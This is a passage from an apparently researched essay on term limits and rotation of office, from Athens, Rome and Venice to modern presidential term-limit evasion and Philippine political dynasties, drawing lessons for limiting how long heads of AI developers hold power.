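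The evidence for this is weak. Plutarch probably did not write the *Lives* attributed to him, and much of their content appears in no other source. The compiler also made mistakes. He says that Lycurgus was nicknamed Ibis, but Fowler notes that the joke, in a play by Aristophanes, was about Lycurgus's grandfather. According to Fowler's notes on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, nobody knows the title of Lycurgus's office. The *Constitution of the Athenians* describes no regular post with such wide powers, so he may have run one or two public funds under a special commission.

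The compiler's claim about the twelve years is easier to believe than his claim about the friends, whom he does not name. He reports that Lycurgus handled 14,000 talents of silver in total and raised the city's revenue to 1,200 talents a year. Twelve years at that rate comes to 14,400 talents, which is close enough to support the claim, unless someone calculated one figure from the other. But he also gives a different total of 18,650 talents, which came from Stratocles, who proposed public honours for Lycurgus after his death.

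If the story that Lycurgus carried on through a friend is true, the Athenians probably knew. Outside a wrestling school he had built, he put up a public record of everything he had done in office. When he was dying, he asked to be carried to the council house to give an account of himself, and only one man came forward to accuse him. The city had crowned him many times, and he had brought in a great deal of money. The head of a successful AI developer who carried on through a friend might be just as popular with investors, staff and customers. Somebody would have to be willing to enforce the limit against a person most of those involved wanted to keep.

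## Rome and Venice: waiting periods, extensions and rotating councils

If Lycurgus really did run Athens's finances through a friend, the city probably benefited. Letting capable men stay in office did far more harm in Rome, because its most important posts came with an army. The Romans elected their leaders for one-year terms, and then had to decide what to do when a war lasted longer. Venice instead kept its head of state, the doge, for life and changed the people around him every few months.

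### Two consuls and a ten-year gap

Two consuls led the Roman Republic and commanded its armies. The Romans elected a pair every year from 367 BC until the Republic ended, according to *Roman Republic* on the history website Key to Umbria. Each consul could block the other, so neither had unchecked power even during his year in office.

Some Romans objected to consecutive consulships long before any law forbade them. Livy writes in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, that senators wanted to re-elect the consul Lucius Quinctius in 460 BC. Quinctius called this lawlessness, and he and his fellow consul announced that they would not allow anyone to vote for him. The voters then chose Quintus Fabius Vibulanus, who had already been consul twice. People seem to have minded a consul returning later much less than one staying in office.

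The Romans made this a rule in 342 BC, after a mutiny in the army. Livy reports that nobody could hold the same office twice within ten years, or two offices in the same year. He was writing three centuries later and was not sure that all of this had happened. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in his history of Rome, checked the story against the lists of consuls. Before 342 BC, men often returned to the consulship after three or four years. Afterwards, gaps of ten years or more were just as common. But he found a great many exceptions, especially in the hard years of war between 320 and 311 BC.

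In emergencies, a Roman consul could name a dictator, who outranked everyone else for at most six months and was supposed to resign as soon as he had finished his task. Key to Umbria describes a case from about 325 BC, when a consul fell dangerously ill on campaign and Lucius Papirius Cursor took over his army as dictator. Because the term was so short, the Romans could give a dictator enormous power and still expect to get it back.

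### Commanders who stayed on

Neither device helped with the most common problem, a war that outlasted the consul's year. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo went to war with Naples and besieged it, but his term ran out before the city surrendered. Recalling him would have meant handing the siege to someone who had not planned it. The people voted to let him keep his command, acting in place of a consul, until he had finished the war. According to *Livy, Periochae 6-10*, an ancient summary of Livy's work, he was the first Roman to have his powers prolonged. Naples surrendered, and he received a triumph, a victory parade through Rome.

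Historians call this prorogation. It separated the command from the office, so two new consuls took over as usual and Publilius kept only his army and his task. Thirty years later, Livy reports, two outgoing consuls received a six-month extension to continue a war in Samnium, in the mountains of southern Italy. Their extension was safer than Publilius's because someone had to decide on a set date whether they should stay longer, while a commander who stays until the war is over has some control over when that is.

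Extensions became routine as Rome conquered territory overseas. A general could hardly sail to Spain, learn who his allies were, win a war and come home within a year. Scipio Africanus commanded in Spain for about five years from 210 BC, and later in Africa until he had beaten Hannibal, after which he went home and gave up his army.

According to Mommsen's account on Ellopos, the Romans suspended the ten-year rule in 217 BC, while Hannibal's army was in Italy, but granted no more exemptions afterwards in the period Mommsen covers. By the end of that period, men seldom held the same office twice. In 180 BC the people went further and required candidates to hold the offices in a fixed order, with minimum ages and gaps between offices.

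### Marius, Sulla and Caesar

Prorogation could put an old commander and a new one in the same place. In 105 BC two Roman armies faced Germanic tribes in southern Gaul, one led by the new consul and the other by Quintus Servilius Caepio, consul the year before. Caepio would not cooperate with the new consul, and the tribes destroyed both armies. An AI developer that kept its former chief executive on to finish a training run could have a similar quarrel over who was in charge.

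After this disaster the Romans elected Gaius Marius, who had just won a war in Africa, consul for 104 BC and each of the next four years. The ten-year rule should have excluded him because he had been consul in 107 BC, and a later law had probably banned second consulships altogether. Marius beat the last of the tribes in 101 BC, so his consulship in 100 BC came after the emergency had ended. He then left office and the Republic survived, but other generals could see that voters would set the rule aside for a man they trusted to win.

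In 88 BC the Senate gave one of that year's consuls, Lucius Cornelius Sulla, command of a war in the east, where soldiers could expect plenty of plunder. The assembly then took the command away and gave it to Marius, who was nearly seventy. Sulla went to his soldiers, who feared Marius would take other men and leave them without the plunder. They marched on Rome with him, though all but one of his senior officers refused.

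Sulla won the civil war that followed, and in 82 BC he became dictator with no time limit. He used the post to bring back the ten-year gap between consulships, fix the order of offices and their minimum ages, and forbid governors to lead armies out of their provinces without permission. Yet he himself became consul again in 80 BC, only eight years after his first term. He did give up the dictatorship and retire, but nobody could have forced him to.

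The restored rules did not last long. Pompey, one of Sulla's generals, became consul in 70 BC although he was below the minimum age and had held none of the lower offices. In 52 BC, when riots in Rome had made elections impossible, he became consul for the third time, just three years after his second term.

Julius Caesar was consul in 59 BC and then received a five-year command in Gaul, which a later law extended by another five years. Under the ten-year rule he could be consul again in 48 BC, and he wanted to go straight from his command to the consulship. His enemies wanted him to give up the army first, which would have made him a private citizen for a time, and they had threatened to prosecute him for what he had done as consul. In January 49 BC Caesar led his soldiers into Italy. One reason to require a period out of office is that it exposes former holders to the law, but this also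 gives those who fear prosecution a reason not to leave.

Caesar's dictatorships lengthened much faster than extensions like Publilius's ever had. He held the post for eleven days in 49 BC while he organised elections. He received it for a year in 48 BC, for ten years in 46 BC, and for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators killed him that March.

### How far the extensions were to blame

Letting one general stay on in 326 BC is unlikely to explain how Rome ended up with a dictator for life, because the Republic lasted another 277 years before Caesar marched into Italy. Sulla needed no extension to march on Rome, since he was still in his year as consul. After Caesar's death, his heir Octavian, who was 19 and had never held office, raised an army from Caesar's old soldiers.

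Sulla, Caesar and Octavian all had soldiers who would follow them against the government. Many of these men owned no land and relied on their general to get them some after the war. Historians used to trace this dependence to Marius, who recruited men without property in 107 BC, but many now think it developed more gradually. Most of Scipio's soldiers had farms to go back to, so they had much less reason to fight for him against Rome.

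Long commands still made a difference. By the time Caesar crossed into Italy, his men had served under him for up to nine years and won a great deal. A general who was replaced after a year could not have built up that kind of loyalty. Extensions probably gave generals time to win their soldiers over, which became dangerous once the soldiers depended on their general for their future.

### Extensions for people who run AI

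The head of an AI developer would often have a good argument for staying past a term limit. A model might be halfway through training, a rival might be about to overtake the company, or someone might have just broken into its systems. Publilius had an equally good argument, but his siege ended. A successful AI developer nearly always has another model in training, so an extension "until the work is finished" could last indefinitely.

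An extension would be safer if it lasted a fixed number of months and needed approval from people the chief executive had not appointed. It could also cover only part of the job, as prorogation did at first. The outgoing chief executive could finish the current model but have no say over the next one or over who ran the company.

Rome is only moderate evidence that exceptions to term limits grow. The Romans ended the exception of 217 BC and extended hundreds of commands without losing control of the commanders. The growth came in bursts, when voters were frightened or a general had an army nearby. But both conditions could easily apply to AI. A company or government that believed it was in a race would be as frightened as the Romans were of the Germanic tribes, and the person asking for more time in office might control the systems everyone relied on.

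The comparison with armies is less exact. Sulla's officers could refuse to march on Rome, and he succeeded only because thousands of ordinary soldiers marched with him. If Hadshar is right that AI systems could do the work of people who might otherwise refuse, the head of a developer would need to win over far fewer people. This would not take years either, because an AI system may, from the first day, obey whoever has the right credentials. A strict term limit would then remove less of the danger than it did in Rome, where building a loyal army took time.

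### A doge who could not open his own letters

Early doges were much more powerful than consuls. They held nearly all authority themselves, and several made a son or brother their partner so that he would succeed them. Da Mosto's *Doge* (1937), an entry in his guide to the Venetian state archive, describes how rich trading families gradually reduced this power in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. The doge became only the first magistrate of a republic, although he still served for life.

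Venetians joked that the doge was just the "inn sign" of their state. He needed permission to leave Venice or to resign, though others could force him to resign. He could not own estates abroad, and neither he nor his relatives could accept gifts. He had to agree any reply to an ambassador with his councillors before giving it. He could not send state letters without their consent or open incoming ones unless they were present.

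Each new doge swore an oath that set out these limits. When he died, a special board revised the oath before his successor took it, and over the centuries it became stricter and more detailed. From 1501 another board investigated whether the dead doge had kept his promises, and his estate could be fined if he had not. Revising the oath while the post was vacant made it easier to set strict limits, because there was no doge to push for looser ones and nobody could be sure who would have to obey the new version.

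Doges who tested the limits got into trouble. Marin Faliero tried to overthrow them and was beheaded in 1355. The nobles later covered his portrait with a curtain, and after a fire destroyed the portrait, they put up a painting of the curtain. Lorenzo Celsi faced an investigation for having someone carry a small sceptre before him at ceremonies. Francesco Foscari became doge in 1423 and served for 34 years, longer than any other doge. In 1457, after his son's trials for corruption and treason, the Council of Ten forced him to step down, and he died a few days later.

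Even so, the doge had some real power. He presided over all the councils and could propose any law in any of them without consulting anyone. Da Mosto thinks that an unusually able doge could have considerable influence. The doge also stayed in office while nearly everyone else at the centre of government was regularly replaced.

### Six months in, six months out

Six councillors, one from each district of the city, kept the closest watch on the doge. According to Da Mosto's *Minor Consiglio* (1937), the Great Council, the assembly of Venetian nobles, elected them for a year. They then had to wait a year, later extended to sixteen months, before serving again. Anyone who refused the job faced a heavy penalty, and the doge's relatives could not hold it. When a doge died, the councillors ran the government until there was a new one. Any one of them could call a meeting of the Great Council,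 so a doge who had won over five councillors could not stop the sixth from calling one.

The savi del Consiglio, or "sages of the council", directed policy day to day. They prepared the Senate's business, drafted its decrees and saw that officials carried them out. According to Da Mosto's *Pien Collegio* (1937), they became a permanent board around 1380, and the Venetians later settled on six members. Each served for six months and then could not serve again for six months.

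Their terms were staggered, with three members starting in each of October, January, April and July. A new savio therefore joined three colleagues who were already three months into the job, and he spent his own last three months with the next group of newcomers. Da Mosto says this was so that the old members could teach the new ones. The six took turns leading the board for a week at a time.

This solved much of the problem that prorogation had solved in Rome. The board always had members who knew the business, and nobody had to stay longer than six months to provide that knowledge. It worked partly because incoming members were already experienced. The Senate chose only its most respected members, who had spent years in other offices, and a former savio could return after six months out. The waiting period did not require the Venetians to bring in new people, so in principle twelve men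 could have filled all six seats forever, each serving for half of every year.

Venice's savi agli ordini, a board that originally looked after shipping and the overseas territories, became a training post for young nobles, who could attend meetings but not vote. An AI oversight body could train future members the same way, so that they learn how the systems work before they have any power over them.

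Some continuity in Venice came from professional secretaries, who did not rotate. They were not nobles, and they often worked for the state for life. In 1459, according to the Archivio di Stato di Venezia (2025), the Council of Ten put one secretary in charge of the secret archive, with four assistants. It barred all nobles from the archive except the savi then in office, and all other secretaries except the chancellor. The secretary in charge therefore kept his access to the secret papers, while a savio lost his when his term ended, although he could remember what he had read.

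The savi left office on time, but their board became more powerful. Together with the doge, his councillors and two junior boards of savi, they formed the College, which discussed most business before the Senate did. From 1526 the College could withhold documents from the Senate if it thought they should stay secret. It could also issue decrees during the Senate's holidays, and suspend the Senate's decrees as long as it explained why at the next session. Da Mosto writes that by the 1700s these powers had made it, in a way, the arbiter of Venetian politics. Each power had a sensible purpose, since foreign affairs need secrecy and emergencies happen during holidays. Because the College's membership kept changing, the Senate may have found it harder to see its growing power as a power grab by any one person.

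### The Council of Ten

In 1310 a group of nobles led by Bajamonte Tiepolo and Marco Querini tried to overthrow the Venetian government. The Great Council responded with a decree, which Da Mosto's *Consiglio dei Dieci* (1937) dates to 10 July, appointing ten men to punish the conspirators and prevent another attack. The new council was supposed to be temporary, but it lasted until the Republic fell nearly five centuries later.

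The ten ordinary members of Venice's Council of Ten served for a year and could not serve two years running. The doge and his six councillors sat with them, which made seventeen. Each month three of the ten took a turn as heads and ran the council's business, a term too short for anyone to build up much personal power.

The Council of Ten as a whole gained a great deal of power. It began by handling threats to the state and gradually took on much wider political and judicial business. By 1457 it could remove a doge. Short terms kept its members from becoming permanent rulers and made it easier for nobles to trust the council with secret trials, since members would soon be ordinary nobles again. But short terms did not limit what the council could do to someone in a given year.

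Frequent turnover also made revenge possible. In *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance*, Knapton, Law and Smith (2014) introduce an essay by Dennis Romano on the trials of Foscari and his son in the mid-fifteenth century. The Ten feared that people they had tried, or those people's relatives, might later judge the Ten's own families. They barred such people from those cases and kept widening the definition of a relative, but in 1458 they cut the ban back sharply because they realised it was hardening the nobles into factions. Cass thinks that someone who expects to change places with his subordinate may treat him better, but the Ten responded to that prospect by trying to keep the people they had tried from judging their families.

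### Choosing an old doge

The Venetians never set a term limit for the doge, but they may have found a substitute in electing old men. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020) argue in *Long live the doge* that the electors did this deliberately, so that doges would not serve long. They studied the 82 doges from 1172, when a small committee began to choose the doge, to the end of the Republic in 1797, and knew the ages of all but four.

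*Long Live the King*, an earlier working paper by the same authors (2018), describes three weaknesses of a legal term limit. A powerful ruler can get rid of it, voters cannot adjust its length to suit the times, and a ruler with a fixed end date has less reason to think beyond it. A term that ends at death avoids all three. The doge could not remove this limit, the electors could pick a younger man when they wanted a longer reign, and the doge could plan for the rest of his life.

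The numbers fit this idea. Merelo (2023) reports in *It's a Doge's Life* that doges served an average of 13.2 years before 1172 and 7.6 years afterwards. From 1423 the average doge was about 70 and a half when elected and served 6.6 years. That group includes Foscari, who was elected at 50. Without him the average term would be a little over six years.

The electors may have chosen old doges to keep reigns short, but they may also have wanted someone easy to control, or someone experienced, since most candidates had spent decades working their way through other offices. Wartime elections could help to separate these explanations. Electors who wanted experience should have wanted it at least as much in a war, while electors who used age to limit a doge's time in power might have accepted a younger man, and a longer reign, when Venice needed strong leadership. Smith and his colleagues name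 several younger doges chosen in a crisis, such as Pietro Gradenigo, elected at 38 in 1289 when the people of Venice were close to revolt. But they admit that the statistical evidence on wars is weaker than these examples suggest.

Merelo tested the dates on a separate dataset, using statistical methods that detect when an average changes. He found a change at 1329 rather than 1172 or 1423, with doges serving about four years less on average after that date. His data include only the years in which each doge took and left office, so they can show that reigns became shorter but not that the electors preferred older men. Choosing older men was an imprecise way to limit time in office. Enrico Dandolo was about 85 when he became doge in 1192, yet he served for thirteen years and helped to conquer Constantinople.

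An AI developer's board could try the same thing by appointing a seventy-year-old chief executive. But a founder is often young and has the job from the start, so nobody had the chance to choose an older candidate.

### Turns within a closed class

Merelo's date comes just after a long series of laws had closed the Great Council to outsiders. Historians call this the Serrata, or closure, and usually date it to 1297, though the laws stretched over more than thirty years. Men now generally needed a father or grandfather who had sat on the council. Historians still argue about whether this shrank the ruling group at first or mostly confirmed who was already in it. The long-run effect is clearer. Nearly all of Venice's rotating posts now went to men of certain families.

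In the early sixteenth century Venice had about 2,500 adult noblemen in a population of more than 100,000, or roughly one person in forty, compared with perhaps one in eight who could hold office in Athens. Until 1423 the electors presented a new doge to the people with the words "This is your Doge, if you like him". After that they dropped even the appearance of public consent and just announced his name.

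Merelo suggests that the closure explains the shorter reigns. A noble family that lost an election could expect another within about six years, and with few rivals it had a reasonable chance of winning one eventually. Waiting was safer than staging a coup. When the pool of families was larger and less settled, any one family's chance was close to zero however often the post came up. Merelo does not test this explanation, but it fits the case of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, which had only a few dozen noble families. Ragusa changed its head of state every month and made him wait two years before serving again.

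If Merelo is right, short terms and a closed class supported each other. Rotation kept the peace among people who were already powerful because there were few of them. An agreement among the heads of the largest AI developers to take turns running a joint safety body might work the same way. Each would have less reason to fight for control of it, since their turn would come soon. The arrangement could last a long time without giving the public any more say.

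### Rotating the overseers around a permanent head

The Venetians kept the doge in office but reduced his powers. This approach is useful when the head of an organization is impractical to replace because he owns most of the votes or knows things that nobody else does. An AI company could let its founder run it for life, provided that trustees or directors with short, staggered terms saw every instruction that changed how a model was trained, just as councillors were present when the doge opened his letters.

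Preventing a founder from acting alone answers part of the objection to a permanent superior. Kolodny asks whether officials have more discretion than the reasons for their power justify, and this restriction leaves the founder with much less discretion. People would still live under the same person for decades, but he would control less.

The people overseeing an AI developer's founder would have to owe him nothing. In Venice, the Great Council elected the doge's councillors and kept his family out. At SpaceX, Musk can elect a majority of the directors, so replacing them every six months would only give him more chances to choose them. The early doges also began with nearly all the power, and the city's richest families took about two hundred years to reduce it. The founder of an AI developer starts with the power too, and he would have to give it up voluntarily or have a government take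 it from him.

A founder could also hold power far longer than the average doge. The Venetians tightened the doge's oath whenever a doge died, which after 1172 happened every seven or eight years on average. A founder who takes control of an AI company at 35 could still be there at 75. Rules that changed only at a vacancy could by then be forty years out of date, so an outside body would have to revise them on fixed dates, while the founder was still in charge and able to resist.

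Overseers also need to understand what they oversee. A savio had three months with experienced colleagues, the help of permanent secretaries, and a lifetime in Venetian politics. Few people would have comparable experience with training AI models, and most of those who did would have worked for the developers. Outsiders would depend heavily on permanent technical staff, who could then decide what the overseers saw.

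Overseers who did their job well might become too powerful themselves. The Council of Ten and the College both gained power over several centuries even though their members left office on time. A body that could read a developer's secret plans and stop its work would be tempted to give orders as well, and a founder who had lost most of his own power could do little to prevent it. Pettit's lifesavers, who have set responses to a few emergencies, are a better model for overseers than the Ten.

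## Whether leaders leave when their terms end

Venice's councillors left office on time for centuries, but each was one of many and could expect another post before long. A modern president has much more to give up. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked for every attempt since 2000 to get around a presidential term limit. In 106 countries, they found 234 occasions up to August 2018 when a president's last permitted term was due to end. On 60 of them, the president or his supporters tried to get around the limit. Six of these attempts were meant to clear the way for a past or future president, and the rest to extend the president's own time in office.

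About a third of presidents who reached the end of their terms reportedly tried to stay, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Sixty out of 234 is closer to a quarter, perhaps because some of the 234 never reached the end of their last term. Whether the overall share is a third or a quarter, most presidents left on time.

The presidents who tried to stay looked for a legal way around the limit. None simply ignored the constitution, though some earlier presidents did, and a previous study found nine such cases between 1870 and 1993. The table shows the main method used in each attempt that Versteeg and colleagues counted.

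| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

A president who delays an election needs an excuse, and usually gains only a year or two. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola delayed one for ten years. His term was due to end in 2002, the year the country's civil war ended, but until 2012 he kept saying that Angola was not ready to vote.

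Two out of three attempts succeeded, but this doesn't mean that most presidents could stay if they tried, because those who expected to fail probably left without trying.

### What stops an amendment

On 25 February 2018 China's Communist Party published constitutional amendments, one of which removed the president's limit of two consecutive terms. The National People's Congress passed them two weeks later, with 2,958 of 2,964 delegates in favour and two against. Xi Jinping would have had to give up the presidency in 2023, but he began a third term that March. The limit had never applied to his more powerful post, general secretary of the party. An AI developer that limited the chief executive's term but not the chairman's would leave a similar gap.

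Versteeg and colleagues found that all sixteen presidents who tried to abolish their term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for an extra term failed. This is probably because the more powerful presidents were the ones who tried to abolish the limit. Bakili Muluzi of Malawi tried both. In 2002 his proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. He then asked for one more term, but by that time churches, students and foreign donors had turned against him, as had some businessmen who hoped the next president would give them government contracts. The second proposal never got out of committee.

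Twelve of the fifteen failed attempts at amendment met unexpected public resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved the change, and protesters burned the Senate's part of the Congress building. Cartes then wrote to the Archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament, and the army then forced out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years.

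The president's own party stopped two more attempts, in Zambia and Nigeria. Domestic courts stopped only one, when Colombia's Constitutional Court barred Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. In 30% of the cases where a president managed to stay, the courts helped him.

Protests can work partly because a term limit is easy to understand. People who disagree on other issues can all see that a president's time is up. A limit on the head of an AI developer might unite people in the same way if it were in a well-known law, but few people outside the company would notice a change to a limit in its bylaws.

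### Attempts since 2018

In 2025, the presidents of six countries (Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau) extended their time in office or removed obstacles to doing so, according to Grothe and Vaughan. Olmedo's *From Term Limits to No Limits* describes how El Salvador's legislature voted by 57 to 3 on 31 July to let presidents run indefinitely. The reform also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. The ruling party said letting presidents run indefinitely would reduce the cost of elections and bring stability. In October, Chad's military government abolished its presidential term limit and lengthened the term from five years to seven.

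Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau had less success. He put off an election due in November 2024 for a year, and the army deposed him when the vote took place.

Two other presidents failed to stay past the end of their terms in 2024. Senegal's Constitutional Council stopped Macky Sall from delaying an election, a rare example of a court enforcing a limit. In Indonesia, party leaders in Joko Widodo's coalition kept him from a third term, though the Constitutional Court let his son run for vice president by making an exception to the age requirement.

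Of the presidents Grothe and Vaughan describe as prolonging their time in office, more than 85% govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. Grothe and Vaughan also say attempts to evade limits are accelerating, but their list of 36 countries doesn't show this, because it includes changes from any year and leaves out presidents who left on time. Some African countries have made their limits harder to amend, for example by requiring larger majorities or an extra referendum (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

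### When leaving is the better choice

A simple condition can show when a holder of power would rather leave than try to stay. Let L be the value to him of life after office, S the value of staying, P the penalty for trying to stay and failing, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. If he tries, he gains S with probability q and loses P with probability 1 − q. He leaves if

L ≥ qS − (1 − q)P.

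Equivalently, he leaves if q is at most (L + P) / (S + P). Suppose L is 2 and S and P are both 10. He then leaves if his chance of success is at most 12/20, or 0.6. If a better retirement raises L to 5, that limit rises to 0.75.

L can also be negative, for example if he fears prosecution, as Caesar did in 49 BC. If L is −5, he leaves only if his chance of success is at most 0.25. An amnesty would raise L, but it would also let officials escape punishment for what they did in office. Rewarding people for leaving would also raise L, and is less troubling. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation gives a prize to African leaders who governed well and served only the time their constitution allowed.

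Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. Other parties also have time to get stronger while the leader is out of office. Dixon and Landau therefore doubt that the American rule, which bars a president for life after two terms, is the best model. Their proposal adds the chance of a second turn to L, but the former president must really be out of power while he waits, or he can control his successor.

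In companies, the penalty P for a failed attempt may be close to zero. A chief executive who asks shareholders to lift a ten-year limit and loses the vote is embarrassed, but probably still retires with his money. When P is zero, he leaves only if q is at most L/S, which is 0.2 with the first set of numbers.

The value of staying, S, could also be far higher for someone who controls advanced AI. A person who believes that the next few years of AI will decide the world's future may think no retirement can compare with being in charge. If S is 100, L is 5 and P is 10, he tries to stay whenever his chance of success, q, is more than about 0.14. AI systems that could do the work of police or soldiers might also raise q.

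### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a holder knows his chance of success, but the twelve presidents who ran into unexpected resistance misjudged theirs. Versteeg and colleagues think this mistake is easy to make in an authoritarian country, where people hide their real opinions and a small protest can suddenly grow. The head of an AI developer could make the same mistake if he asked only employees whose jobs depended on him.

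Leaders can reduce their risk by testing opinion before they commit to seeking another term. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Kagame said nothing official about his own plans until a referendum had approved the change, so he would have lost little if the campaign had failed. In 2018 Donald Trump praised Xi for becoming president for life and joked that Americans might try it someday. Common Dreams (2026) reports that in February 2026 he asked a crowd in Texas whether he should "do one more term". According to CREW's *Presidential term limits and the 22nd Amendment*, he has also said it is "pretty clear" that he may not run again. Versteeg and colleagues count such talk as an attempt only if the president takes concrete steps, but it lets leaders see how people react.

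The penalty for trying to stay also depends on when the leader gives up. Four of the twelve presidents who met public resistance backed down quickly. Others continued, and sometimes the protests became deadly. A harsh penalty may stop a leader from trying to stay, but once he has tried, it gives him a reason not to back down. Cartes finished his term and handed over to an elected successor, and that might have been harder if he had expected to go to prison for trying to stay.

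The condition also treats the attempt as a single decision by one person. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan escaped his term limit in stages. The peace agreement that ended a civil war had limited the president to one seven-year term. A referendum in 2003 allowed him two more, and another in 2016 removed his limit entirely. Other people also influence the decision. Ministers and relatives who would lose their jobs may push a tired leader to stay, while party colleagues who want his job may push him out.

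Some leaders leave because they think they should. George Washington stepped down after two terms although no law required it, and nearly every president followed his example until Franklin Roosevelt. Versteeg and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how many presidents leave because of the limit itself rather than custom or a wish to retire.

### Leaving the post and keeping the power

A holder can satisfy the condition while giving up little power. When Putin reached his limit in 2008, he backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became prime minister. Versteeg and colleagues cite observers who thought that Putin still made the main decisions, including during that year's war with Georgia and the financial crisis. Leaving the presidency was therefore worth almost as much to him as keeping it. If L is 9, S is 10 and P is 10, a president would leave the post even with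 a 95% chance of being able to stay.

After Putin returned to the presidency, Russia's 2020 constitutional amendments capped presidents at two terms but did not count the terms he had already served, so he could remain until 2036.

Most presidents who try to keep power through a chosen successor fail. In 2002 Daniel arap Moi of Kenya chose Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior colleagues whom Moi had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won the election. Versteeg and colleagues count only two successes, and one of them is doubtful. In Azerbaijan, Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father, Heydar, in October 2003, but Heydar was already very ill and died that December. Ilham remained in power, but Heydar had almost no time to direct him.

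Successors can also turn on the people who chose them. When dos Santos retired in Angola in 2017, his chosen successor, João Lourenço, dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company within two months. A former president usually can't dismiss a disloyal successor, but someone who keeps most of the votes in a company can. This would make it easier to run an AI developer through a placeholder than to run a country through one.

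### Families that outlast the limit

Many politicians in the Philippines have kept power through relatives after reaching their term limits, as Lycurgus may have done through a friend. The country's 1987 constitution limited members of Congress and provincial governors to three consecutive three-year terms. It also required Congress to ban political dynasties but left the definition to Congress. Politicians from these families dominated Congress, and more than twenty years later it still had not passed a definition.

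Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, tested whether the term limits weakened the families. He collected the names and votes of about 7,000 candidates for Congress and governorships between 1946 and 2007, and identified relatives by shared surnames within each province. This method would produce many false matches in most countries. They are less common in the Philippines because the colonial governor assigned different surnames to different towns in 1849, though some probably remain.

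Querubin compared politicians in their third term with those in their second, before and after the limits. Before martial law ended regular elections in 1972, neither group had to leave. After 1987, third-term politicians had to leave, while second-term politicians could run once more. If the limits worked, the chance that a politician's family stayed in power should have fallen between the two periods for third-term politicians, relative to second-term ones.

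The limits removed individuals from their posts, but many moved to another one. When Querubin counted these moves as staying in office, the estimated effect for governors fell by about 65% and was no longer statistically significant. The effect for members of Congress fell by only about a fifth, partly because a governor can choose which of a province's districts to run in, while several members of Congress may have to compete for one governorship. When he also counted relatives who took over the old post, he found no significant effect on whether the family stayed in power.

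This does not prove that the effect was zero, but the most obvious flaw in the comparison should have made the limits look more effective than they were. After 1987, weaker politicians seem to have reached a third term more often. They would have been less likely to stay in power even without a limit, so Querubin could have mistaken their weakness for an effect of the limit.

The families used several methods. Antonio Cuenco, a congressman from Cebu City, left in 1998 after three terms, and his wife Nancy took the seat. She served one term, and he returned in 2001 for three more. In the province of Camiguin, Pedro Romualdo moved from Congress to the governorship in 1998, and his son Jurdin took his seat. When both reached their limits in 2007, they swapped posts. The Romualdos then held two important posts instead of one. Term limits can therefore make a family more powerful by giving it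 a reason to bring more relatives into politics.

*Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) found a similar pattern among mayors. Term limits led to a large increase in the number of women who ran and won, but the whole increase came from female relatives of mayors who had reached their limit. Someone who ignored family ties might have concluded that the limits had opened politics to outsiders.

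Querubin also found signs that the limits protected politicians during their first two terms. Before 1972, 45% of first-term members of Congress won a second term, compared with 63% after 1987. Every congressional race before 1972 had more than one candidate, but 63 races after 1987 had only one. Good challengers seem to have waited for the seat to become vacant. Television and larger budgets for members of Congress may explain some of the change. Directors of an AI developer might likewise wait for a bad chief executive to leave if his term ended in two years, instead of dismissing him.

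Removing term limits would not necessarily weaken political families in the Philippines either. In the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Lifting term limits won't end political dynasties*, a researcher named Mendoza argues that lifting the limits alone would secure the families' position, and that the country also needs stronger parties and rules on dynasties. At an AI developer, a limit could apply to the founders as a group, for example by requiring that every second chief executive come from outside that group.

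### Rivals who agree to take turns

If the next leader in a rotation is a rival, they are unlikely to be a placeholder and have a strong reason to insist on the handover. The Comoros, a country of three islands in the Indian Ocean, tried this kind of rotation after one of them, Anjouan, attempted to secede in 1997. Under an agreement and a new constitution in 2001, the presidency passed from island to island every four years. Voters on the island whose turn it was chose three candidates, and then the whole country chose among them, so the other islands had some say over who became president.

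The rotation of the Comorian presidency among the islands worked for one full cycle. Azali Assoumani of Grande Comore, who had first taken power in a coup, left office in 2006. Ahmed Abdallah Sambi of Anjouan followed him, and Ikililou Dhoinine of Mohéli, the smallest island, took over in 2011. By then the term was five years. Azali won again in 2016, when Grande Comore's second turn came. Two years later his government put Sambi under house arrest and held a referendum that allowed a president two consecutive terms. Azali won elections in 2019 and 2024, so Anjouan did not get the turn it was due in 2021.

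Azali's choices fit Dixon and Landau's argument. In 2006 he was 47 and could return in about ten years. If he had left in 2021, he would have been 62 and Grande Comore's next turn would not have come until 2031, so the prospect of returning was worth much less to him.

In Yugoslavia the outgoing head of the presidency left, but his successor could not take over. After the country's longtime ruler, Josip Broz Tito, died in 1980, eight representatives of its republics and provinces shared the presidency, and the chair passed to a different one every May. In May 1991 it was the turn of Stjepan Mesić, a Croat who supported Croatian independence. The members still had to vote for him, which was normally a formality. But the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had gained control of the votes of Kosovo and Vojvodina, and Montenegro was his ally. Mesić received four votes and needed five.

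The country had no head of state for about six weeks, while Croatia and Slovenia declared independence and fighting began. The members accepted Mesić at the start of July, under pressure from European governments, but by then he had little control over the army.

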